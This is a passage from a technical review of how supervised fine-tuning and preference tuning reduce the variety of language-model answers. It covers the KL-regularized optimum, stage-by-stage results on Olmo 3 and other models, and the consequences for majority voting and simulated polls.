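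For forecasts, the view implies that a crowd is useful only to the extent that its members make different errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weak correlation between errors "rather than mere spread among the estimates". In the simulated poll, a model that misrepresents how drivers feel about the parking charge will get the shares wrong even if its replies vary as much as real ones. Jang and colleagues accept a version of this, since both of their remedies depend on the information the model already has about the population.

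### Where the positions fit together

The three views conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the error of an average is written as μ² + A + B/N, the lost-variety and quality-control views mostly concern B, the variation between samples, while the shared-error view concerns A. Tuning could shrink B, most of what it removed could be noise, and A could still be larger than either effect. Karouzos and colleagues themselves partly accept the quality-control view. They divide the lost variety into wrong answers that disappeared and a real narrowing among correct ones, and conclude that both views are right "in task-dependent proportions".

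When a model's answers lose variety, they can also repeat the same errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on factual questions. The post-trained models made ten to thirty-five times as many errors with near certainty, and when Huang and colleagues sampled those questions ten more times, about two thirds of the errors came back unchanged. Some of this repetition is expected because they had selected errors the model was nearly certain of, but that selection doesn't explain the increase in such errors. The increase matters for voting because a correct answer that would beat scattered errors can lose when many of the wrong answers give the same false name.

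Something similar may happen between models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models become more similar as they become more capable, and that the trend is steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. The paper suggests that this is because developers used similar instruction data. If so, shared errors do limit a crowd of models, as the shared-error view holds, but tuning may contribute to those errors.

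### Where they part

Five disagreements remain, and evidence can bear on each of them.

One position concerns which training stage narrows the output. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes most of the narrowing, preference tuning does little of the harm, even if finished models are poorly suited to voting or polling. The shared-error view also requires that base models already have most of the shared error before any of these stages begins.

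The lost-variety and quality-control views also differ on whether the missing variety was useful. For maths and code, researchers can check whether the correct answers alone became more alike after tuning. Opinion polls have no correct answers, so researchers have to compare the models' answers with those of real people.

All three positions allow that tuning can shrink the gain from combining answers. But only a drop in the accuracy of the combined answer would show that tuning had made a technique worse, and detecting one requires comparing a vote of forty samples from the base model with a vote of forty from the tuned model.

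The more mistakes models from different developers share, the less a mixed crowd of them can help. If tuning is responsible, tuned models from different developers should share more mistakes than their base models do at the same accuracy.

Finally, the positions differ on whether and how to recover the lost variety in answers. Karouzos and colleagues expect the remedy to come from training, while Jang and colleagues think prompts can provide part of it. On the quality-control view, little of the variety is worth recovering. The riskiest prediction follows from the shared-error view, that a remedy can make answers much more varied and still leave the combined answer about as wrong as before.

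## Is preference tuning what makes answers alike?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect preference tuning to make a model's answers more alike. It is harder to show that preference tuning had this effect on any particular model, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nearly always comes first and can have the same effect.

### What a reward does to the odds

The reward and the drift penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combine into a single objective. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model gives it. The starting model, called the reference, is usually the one that SFT produced. Training tries to maximise

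J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly divergence is penalized.

To find the best π, we write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Now let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

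where Z is whatever number makes these probabilities add up to one. Substituting gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The inventors of direct preference optimization (DPO) derived it from this same formula, so in theory it has the same kind of optimum.

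GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare two answers, a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β].

Suppose the reference is equally likely to write a friendly letter to the landlord or a firm one, and the friendly letter scores 0.1 higher. The result depends heavily on β:

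| β | Odds of friendly to firm | Friendly letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 to 1 | practically all |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a perfectly trained model would in practice never write the firm letter, even though the two letters are almost equally good. Researchers call this narrowing to one or a few answers "mode collapse".

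A reward gap of this size doesn't require raters to agree. Reward models are commonly based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers a to b is 1 / (1 + exp[r(b) − r(a)]). If 60 per cent of raters prefer the friendly letter, the gap in reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 1, the tuned model would write the friendly letter 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the figure would be 98 per cent, even though only 60 per cent of raters prefer that letter.

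The KL penalty offers some protection. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference could give, so the model can't collapse completely. But if the firm letter has a probability of 4 × 10^−44, forty samples will almost certainly not include it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising average reward pushes the model towards a single answer, and that the penalty only counters that push.

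Some researchers had hoped to fix this by swapping the two distributions inside the penalty, because the swapped version is known for spreading probability widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the swap changes the optimum to β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. For the two letters at β = 0.001, the firm letter still turns up only about once in 200 samples, though that is far more often than under the earlier odds of 10^43 to 1.

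The formula also shows how tuning can change the most likely answer, which a large majority vote depends on. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 started out 6.7 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. By the formula, the two should be equally likely when β is 0.132, and the most likely answer did change when the researchers lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10.

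In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by contrast, correct answers usually tie with a reward of 1, so the exponential factor is the same for all of them. At the optimum, the odds between two correct answers stay where the reference had them, whatever β is. If the reference solves the duck-egg problem by one method fifteen times as often as by another, so will the tuned model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of mode collapse too, because a correct answer that was rare relative to another stays so, but failing to widen the distribution is different from narrowing it. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect narrowing from preference tuning, where rewards nearly always differ a little, and a weaker reason to expect it among the correct answers after RLVR.

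All of this describes the end point of perfect training. Real training uses a finite set of prompts and a reward model that makes mistakes, and it stops early. The formula therefore gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but not how far any model has moved.

### If raters prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this when they compare answers, the reward will contain a bonus for typical text. Zhang and colleagues write it as

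r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is how useful the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. They use the base model as the reference, since its probabilities are a fair measure of how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp[r_true(y)/β].

Whenever α is positive, the exponent is above 1, which sharpens the probabilities in the sense used earlier. Cubing the probabilities of X, Y and Z corresponds to α = 2β. The bias matters most when many answers are about equally useful, as with jokes or poems, because it then determines which of them become more likely. If two equally good letters start at 60 and 40 per cent, they would stay there without the bias, but an exponent of 3 moves them to 77 and 23 per cent.

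To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues checked whether raters found more typical answers more helpful. They used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both with a margin of 0.07.

This is decent evidence that α is above zero, but it doesn't give the exponent for a real model. Taken at face value, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would mean an exponent of 6.7, which would give X 97 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. The paired answers were also matched only on correctness, so they could still differ in other qualities. A clearly written answer is probably both more helpful and more predictable,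 so some of the measured bias is probably good judgement.

### A mistaken attribution in 2022

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 hadn't been trained with RLHF, but much of the early discussion blamed RLHF for its repetitive answers. In 2022, users noticed that the model kept giving nearly identical replies to the question "are bugs real?", saying that there was no single answer. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. A widely read online post described this as mode collapse due to RLHF.

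It then emerged that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by SFT, on answers written by people and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7, and the post was corrected. A reply in early 2023 reported tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and this model no longer favored 97. The base model's answers were the least random of the three on one prompt, but the models' order varied across several prompts.

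The reply didn't rule out RLHF as a cause either. It measured how uncertain a model was about the next token, and critics pointed out that a model can be uncertain at every token and still always reach the same outcome. Their example was an OpenAI model that had been trained too hard to produce cheerful text and reportedly steered every story towards a wedding party. The line between the two methods is also blurred for text-davinci-002, because SFT on top-rated samples is a way of learning from human preferences, even though it uses no comparisons or reward model.

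Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared RLHF with SFT more carefully in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the study found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to the variety of responses to general instructions.

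### Olmo 3, one stage at a time

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to find out which training stage narrows the range of answers. They gave each checkpoint 15 tasks, including summaries, code, school maths, stories and contested questions, and drew 16 samples per prompt at temperature 0.6. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

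The checkpoints cover the base model and its three training routes: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO. For the Think route, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct route, it used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks:

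| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In the Think route, preference tuning barely changed variety, because SFT had already removed most of it. In the Instruct route, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. Both routes end with nearly the same amount of variety.

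The table's −38 for Instruct SFT combines a steep fall and a partial recovery, because Instruct training began from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. At that point the Think model had only 38 per cent of the base model's variety, and a second round of SFT, on broader data, raised this to 62 per cent. SFT can therefore increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it.

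Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO did little in the Think route because the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the model already said, which left little to learn from the difference. This explanation fits poorly, because Olmo 3's developers mostly took the two answers from other models, a large one and a small one, rather than from the model itself. The preference data also differed between the routes. Instruct had about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model, while Think had 200,000. Two routes are too few to tell whether the starting point or the pairs made DPO more damaging in one than in the other.

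The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning on its own is harmless, because these models improved much less than the final Think model, and a model that has changed little will keep most of its variety whatever the method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model was right on about 56 per cent of attempts, the RL-Zero models on 50 to 61 per cent, and the final Think model on 93 per cent. The effect of RLVR also varied a lot by task. In the Instruct route, it removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety on GSM8K, against 5 per cent on average.

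The answers lost variety in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, the Think route's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied. Critics saw the same problem in the 2023 reply, which used uncertainty about the next word as a measure of variety among whole answers.

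Another possible explanation was that reasoning before answering led the Think models to the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems, but the answers stayed as alike as before on nearly every task. The narrowing therefore comes from what the models learned, rather than from reasoning before they answer.

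Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked a much larger model, Tülu 3 with 70 billion parameters, to continue poems. On a scale where 100 per cent means completely unrelated texts, the base model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and to 10.8 per cent after DPO. SFT caused the larger drop in points, but DPO then cut the remaining score by about half.

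### Models asked to pick at random

Jang and colleagues used their test of stated odds, such as 70–30, to compare base and tuned models directly, with 200 samples per target. The average total variation distances over five targets were:

| Model family | How the developers tuned it | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | a process based on RLHF | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | SFT, with no RLHF described | 0.20 | 0.45 |
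| Qwen2.5 7B | several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned model did worse than the base model in every family, though Llama was a clear exception on the 70–30 choice, where its distance from the target fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after tuning. Preference tuning can't be necessary for the failure, since Mistral's tuned model didn't have it and still did worse than Llama's. The base models weren't good at the task either, and failed both of the more complicated five-way targets.

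Jang and colleagues then followed OLMo-2, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, through its training stages. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO added almost the same amount, 0.085 and 0.090, and RLVR added 0.031.

Further training does not by itself have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model with further pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly code, but no training to follow instructions. Its distance from the target was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.540.

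In another control, Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned successor to get the change that tuning made. They then added different amounts of this change to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. With the Qwen2.5 models, the distance from the target was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The probability of the model's most likely answer rose with the distance, from 0.59 to 0.95, so the models became more one-sided and not just less accurate.

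They did the same for OLMo-2 using only the change from SFT. The distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317 with the full change and to 0.410 with a quarter more. This is the clearest evidence that SFT alone can cause the failure, since no preference tuning had happened yet. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that each stage builds on the last, so their figures show where the damage accumulated but not what each stage, including DPO, would do alone.

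People also rarely ask a chat assistant to follow stated odds, such as being right 70 per cent of the time, and developers have little reason to train for it. On most questions, a model that always gives its best answer is behaving as intended. The results apply more readily to simulated respondents, who are supposed to differ, than to voting on maths problems.

### Fine-tuning can also leave answers too varied

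Whether SFT narrows or widens a model's answers probably depends on the training examples. Skobelev and colleagues analyze this in theory, measuring sameness by the collision probability, Σ π(y)², which is the chance that two independent samples are identical. For answers X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.38. Cubing those probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises it to 0.64. They then divide the model's collision probability by that of the people or texts it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. The cubed distribution has a ratio of 1.7 to the original.

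SFT trains a model to match the distribution its examples come from. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers are identical, can't differ from the target's by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's. So a model that matches its target closely must also have about the right amount of variety. Until then, it can be too uniform or too varied. Random variation between training runs makes models too uniform on average, but a model that starts out with very spread-out answers may not have narrowed enough yet. When they trained thousands of small models on artificial languages, those with the least data were too varied in one of the two set-ups, and most of the others were too uniform.

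They then tested four small models that Google and Alibaba had already tuned for chat. Compared with accepted human solutions to programming problems, programs from both of Google's Gemma models were more alike and those from both of Alibaba's Qwen models were less alike. The ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and further SFT on human solutions moved all four towards 1. Some of Qwen's extra variety may be worthless, though. The human programs were all correct, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so a model could score as more varied by making more kinds of mistake.

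In a similar test with answers to opinion surveys, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. One Qwen model began with roughly human variety. Fine-tuning it on a small number of human answers reduced that variety, raising its ratio as high as 2.22 on one survey, but training on more answers restored it. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10 per cent of human variety on all three surveys. Developers who fine-tune on a few hundred examples could therefore see a collapse in variety that preference tuning did not cause.

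This helps explain the Olmo 3 results, where training on examples from two related teachers made the answers less varied and training on a broader set then restored some of the variety. Standard preference tuning can't be fixed this way, because more preference data only bring the model closer to an optimum that is itself concentrated on a narrow range of answers.

### How much preference tuning contributes

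Three of these model families allow a rough division between SFT and DPO. The last column gives the part of their combined effect that came with DPO:

| Models | What changed | At SFT | At DPO | DPO's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | variety in meaning, 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | variety in meaning, 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | 38% |
| Tülu 3 70B | variety in meaning, poems | −54% | −22% | 29% |
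| OLMo-2 | distance from stated odds | +0.085 | +0.090 | 51% |

Preference tuning does make answers more alike, but in these models it accounts for between almost none and about half of the effect. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually contributed at least as much, and in Mistral's case it was enough by itself. The claim that RLHF or DPO is what makes chat models repetitive is therefore too strong.

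These percentages depend on the order of training. SFT comes first and can remove any of the base model's variety, while DPO can remove only what remains. Of the variety present when DPO began, it removed about 11 per cent in the Think route, 37 per cent in the Instruct route and 48 per cent in Tülu 3. Relative to the checkpoint where Instruct training began, SFT made the answers more varied, and DPO was the main stage that narrowed them. Preference tuning seems to do the most harm to models that still have variety to lose, so if developers broaden their SFT examples, DPO may undo much of the gain.

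Preference tuning may also be indirectly responsible for some of the narrowing attributed to SFT. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers in the Think route, was trained partly on rewards from preference models. A model that imitates its answers will copy any narrowness in them, which will look like an effect of SFT when training stages are compared. None of these experiments measured how much variety the teachers had lost before they wrote the examples.

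The stage-by-stage figures all come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tuned with DPO. The proportions could be quite different in the leading companies' models, which most people use. To separate the two causes properly, someone would have to compare an untuned base model with copies of it trained by SFT alone, by preference tuning alone and by both, using examples of known variety.

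## Was the lost variety worth having?

Researchers find out how much of the lost variety was useful by measuring variety only among answers that pass a quality test. For example, a program may only have to run, while a maths solution has to reach the right number and a story has to satisfy a judge, usually another language model.

### Counting only the answers that pass

Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 programming tasks with no right answer. Each prompt describes the input a program will receive, such as up to thirty sets of four numbers, and the model decides what to compute from it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program passed if it ran and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all the test inputs, so renaming the variables didn't make a new program. The main score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different passing programs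 divided by 32.

Models tuned with SFT alone, DPO or reinforcement learning all beat their base models on this score. Preference-tuned models also scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models. But among passing programs alone, they scored 1.31 standard deviations lower than SFT models, because their working programs duplicated one another more. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked.

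Shypula and colleagues used a different formula to compare passing programs, because the first would penalise whichever model had more of them. A model that can write only two kinds of program would score at most 2/4, or 0.5, with four passing programs, and at most 2/32, or 0.06, with thirty-two. The new formula is the share of pairs of programs that differ. As the number of samples grows, this share approaches one minus the collision probability instead of continuing to fall.

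It is harder to say which kind of training produced the advantage over SFT. DPO models did not score significantly higher than SFT models, but models with a further stage of reinforcement learning, RLVR, did. RLVR probably wasn't the source of the gain, though, because these models scored no higher than they had straight after DPO. The two comparisons may differ because the RLVR models all belonged to the Tülu 3 family, while the DPO models also included the older Tülu 2 family.

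For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, rate each story's quality and each pair's similarity. The score for a pair is the product of the two quality ratings and the pair's dissimilarity. The paper reports an even larger advantage over SFT here, of 1.54 standard deviations, but its raw scores don't show one. These are the scores for the models with 8 billion parameters, out of 100 and averaged over three prompt formats:

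| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1) | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| After SFT (Tülu 3) | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| After DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| After RLVR | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO then raised quality by more than half and cut dissimilarity by nearly half, which left the score about the same. The 70-billion-parameter models follow the same pattern, scoring 15.3 for the base model, 19.4 after SFT and 18.1 for the final model. So there is good evidence that tuned models write more usable and different stories than base models, but it is doubtful that preference tuning adds to what SFT achieved. The score is a product that counts quality twice and dissimilarity once. Someone who wants fresh ideas more than polish could reasonably give dissimilarity the greater weight, and would then conclude that DPO did harm.

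### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake and colleagues looked for useful content that appears in a base model's answers but is missing from those of its tuned version. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version, drawing five answers to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open requests, such as how to manage one's time better.

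On the contested questions, the average answer grew from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's rating of its helpfulness rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. The vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means both use exactly the same words. Greater length may explain part of that increase, since longer answers use more of the words that belong to a subject, but it can't explain all of it. Answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, averaged only 98 words but overlapped even more (0.45).

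GPT-4 then judged how much of each base answer's content the chat model's answer covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content the chat model had left out were mostly unhelpful. Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the contested questions by the side they took. The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides each time it was sampled. This supports their view that variety across answers moves into each single answer.

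A result from Karouzos and colleagues fits this account. On contested questions, they scored how far a model's answers contradict one another, with 1 as the neutral point. The base model scored 1.09 and the final Instruct model 0.95, so the answers went from slightly contradicting one another to slightly agreeing. This could happen because two-sided answers replaced one-sided ones or because one side disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which perspectives a model has lost.

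The coverage test's judge, GPT-4, is itself a tuned chat model, so it may mark down the kind of answer that tuning discourages. A blunt, one-sided argument might get a low mark on its own but still be worth having as one of five.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether tuned models produce anything their base models can't. They gave the base model examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the chat model's answer to the current question, then kept whichever of five attempts came closest to that answer. On the open requests, the overlap between that attempt and the chat model's answer was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two of the chat model's answers. On the contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that the tuned model's outputs correspond to the useful part of the base model's distribution.

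The comparison is lenient because the summary reveals much of the content and the best of five attempts is compared with an average. It also shows only that the base model can produce the tuned model's answers. Someone who samples from the tuned model needs to know the reverse, whether it can still produce the base model's good answers, and only the coverage test provides evidence on that.

With a simpler prompt, made up of general instructions and three worked examples written by people, the base model's answers to the open requests scored 4.3 for helpfulness and overlapped by 0.24, compared with 4.9 and 0.34 for the chat model. Prompting alone produced most of the chat model's gain in helpfulness and about half of its increase in overlap.

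### Variety among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance in meaning among all sixteen answers to a prompt, D_a, and among the correct answers alone, D_c. If tuning removes only errors, D_a falls and D_c stays put. If the correct answers also become more alike, D_c falls too, and

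share of real narrowing = (fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a).

On the school maths problems of GSM8K, for example, D_a fell from 0.172 for the base Olmo 3 model to 0.051 for the final Think model, and D_c fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The share is 0.085/0.121, or 70 per cent. The paper's text gives one figure or range per type of task, and the scores it lists for the final models imply somewhat different ones:

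| Task | What counts as correct | Share in the text | Share from final models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with formatting rules) | obeying the rules | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | the right final answer | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | passing the tests | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | passing the tests | under 10% | 10% (Instruct) |

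The largest discrepancy is on MBPP. Since 62 and 38 add up to 100, the text may mistakenly give the share due to removed errors. Either way, much of the loss on most of these tasks was real narrowing.

The HumanEval figure is weak evidence that tuning removed only errors on that benchmark. According to the paper's pass rates, the base model solved only 14 per cent of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts. D_c can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's D_c comes from a small number of problems, probably easy ones with one obvious solution. The tuned models' D_c comes from nearly all 164 problems. D_c may have hardly fallen partly because the base model's figure was low to begin with.

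IFEval is the closest of these tasks to ordinary writing. A prompt might ask for a letter of a certain length with no commas, and an answer that breaks these rules can be as original as one that follows them. Filtering out the answers that break the rules therefore removes little variety, and nearly all of the narrowing remains among those that pass. This suggests that on open-ended tasks much of the lost variety did not come from errors, though an answer can follow the rules and still be poor.

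Real narrowing can also come with better answers. On story prompts, where tuning removed most of the variety in meaning, a language-model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons. This helps a reader who wants one story, but an editor who wants sixteen different ones gains less than the ratings suggest.

### What an effective count of 1.3 to 1.6 means

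Karouzos and colleagues also express variety as an effective number of distinct answers, called the Vendi score. They compute the similarity of every pair of answers, put the results in a table, divide by the number of answers K and find the table's eigenvalues, λ_i, which add up to one. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

The score is 1 when the answers are identical and K when they are completely unrelated. On most of the checkable tasks, the correct answers of the final Think and Instruct models score 1.3 to 1.6.

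The score does not count solution methods, because many slight variations on one text can score about the same as identical texts with a single rare alternative. Sixteen answers that are all 0.05 apart score 1.37, while fourteen identical answers and two copies of an unrelated one score 1.46. On GSM8K, the Think model's correct answers are on average 0.05 apart and score 1.3, so slight variation is the more likely explanation there.

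The base model's correct maths answers score only 1.6 to 1.7, so there was little variety of this kind to lose. The score also tends to rise with the number of correct answers, which favours the more accurate model. On geometry problems, the base model had about four correct answers in sixteen and the Think model about eight. Four answers separated by the base model's average distance of 0.145 would score 1.59, and eight separated by the Think model's average of 0.091 would score 1.54. These scores are almost equal, even though the Think model's average distance is more than a third smaller.

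### From the measures to the techniques

A majority vote counts only final answers, so sixteen correct solutions that each use a different method have the same effect as sixteen copies of one correct solution. This counts against the argument by Karouzos and colleagues that near-identical correct answers limit majority voting.

Whether the wrong answers differ or agree matters more, but D_c excludes them. D_c is at most an indirect sign of how much they vary, because a model that still uses several methods may also make more varied mistakes.

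Best-of-n with a reliable checker gains most from rare correct answers to hard problems. D_c excludes problems with fewer than two correct answers, so it misses the loss of a solution that the base model found once in sixteen attempts.

Effective semantic diversity is closer to what a tenant choosing among drafts of a letter needs. But the tenant keeps only one draft, so a model that writes two excellent letters and nothing else usable would serve them better than one that writes five passable letters, even though the second model scores higher on this measure.

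None of the three studies tested forecasts. Their filters would be hard to apply to forecasts because nobody can sort predictions of 30 and 60 per cent into correct and incorrect before the event. The two-sided answers that Lake and colleagues found are therefore no evidence that a tuned model's single forecast is more accurate.

A quality filter could even do harm in a simulated poll, where a two-sided answer can't stand in for residents who disagree. The filter might discard "No, it's just another tax on drivers" because it would get low marks as an essay, and the poll would then undercount residents who would answer that way.

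## Does majority voting still help tuned models?

Karouzos and colleagues took votes among 16 samples from each of their Olmo 3 models, which allows a direct comparison between base and tuned models.

### Smaller gains from better models

On GSM8K's school maths problems, the base model got 56.0 per cent right with one answer and 80.4 per cent with a majority vote, a gain of 24.4 points. The final Think model went from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent, or two more problems out of 500. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers. A single answer from Think still beats the base model's vote by 12.6 points.

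The raw gains are hard to compare because Think had only 7 points left to gain. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining errors that voting removes:

(accuracy of the vote − accuracy of one answer) / (1 − accuracy of one answer).

Voting removed 55 per cent of the base model's errors (24.4 of 44.0 percentage points) and 6 per cent of Think's (0.4 of 7.0). The base model gained about sixty times as many points as Think, but the share of errors removed was only about ten times as large. Voting raised the final Instruct model's accuracy from 80 to 87.6 per cent, removing 38 per cent of its errors, even though it had also gone through preference tuning.

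Part of the remaining gap arises because Think had less room to improve. A vote can only return an answer that appears in at least one sample, and on GSM8K each model's 16 samples included the correct answer for 94 to 97 per cent of problems. Voting could therefore have raised Think's score by at most about 4 points, compared with 39 for the base model. Many of Think's errors were on problems it got wrong in all 16 samples.

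Another way to remove the effect of the starting point is to compare models that are equally accurate with one answer. Karouzos and colleagues do this on MATH-Algebra problems with an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed. Both got about 49 per cent right with one answer, but voting added 15 percentage points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. RL-Zero's correct answers were also about twice as far apart in meaning as Think's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling.

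The base model makes this conclusion doubtful:

| Model on MATH-Algebra | One answer | Gain from voting | Distance among correct answers | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero (maths) | 49% | +15 | 0.119 | 79% |
| Base | 50% | +9 | 0.119 | 76% |
| Think, reasoning suppressed | 49% | +7 | 0.055 | 68% |

The base model's correct answers were exactly as varied as RL-Zero's, but its gain was closer to Think's. Part of the difference may be that the suppressed Think model never found the right answer to about a third of the problems (last column), and voting can't help with those. Suppressing the reasoning also puts the model in a mode it wasn't trained for. In normal use, a single answer from Think was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for RL-Zero with voting.

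Headroom also affects how to interpret *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025). Loo gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of competition maths problems and had a second model pick the most consistent answer from up to 15 samples. Accuracy rose from 98 per cent with one sample to 99.2 with three and 99.6 with 15. Loo considers this gain too small to justify using 15 times the tokens, and for most purposes it is. But using 15 samples removed four fifths of the errors made with one, a larger share than for the base Olmo model on GSM8K.

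Loo's numbers are very small, though. The tests of a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used 250 questions each. If the Pro test did too, Pro's errors fell from five to one. Flash-Lite got one more factual question right, a gain of 0.4 per cent, and its maths score dipped slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo suggests that extra samples add noise, but a dip of a question or two could easily be chance.

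### Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

Base and tuned models differ in many ways at once. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model with itself. A setting in the prompt controls whether Alibaba's Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering. Althoubi ran the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters in both modes, along with four other models, and drew eight samples from each setup for each of 1,171 problems, or 74,944 samples in total.

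The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

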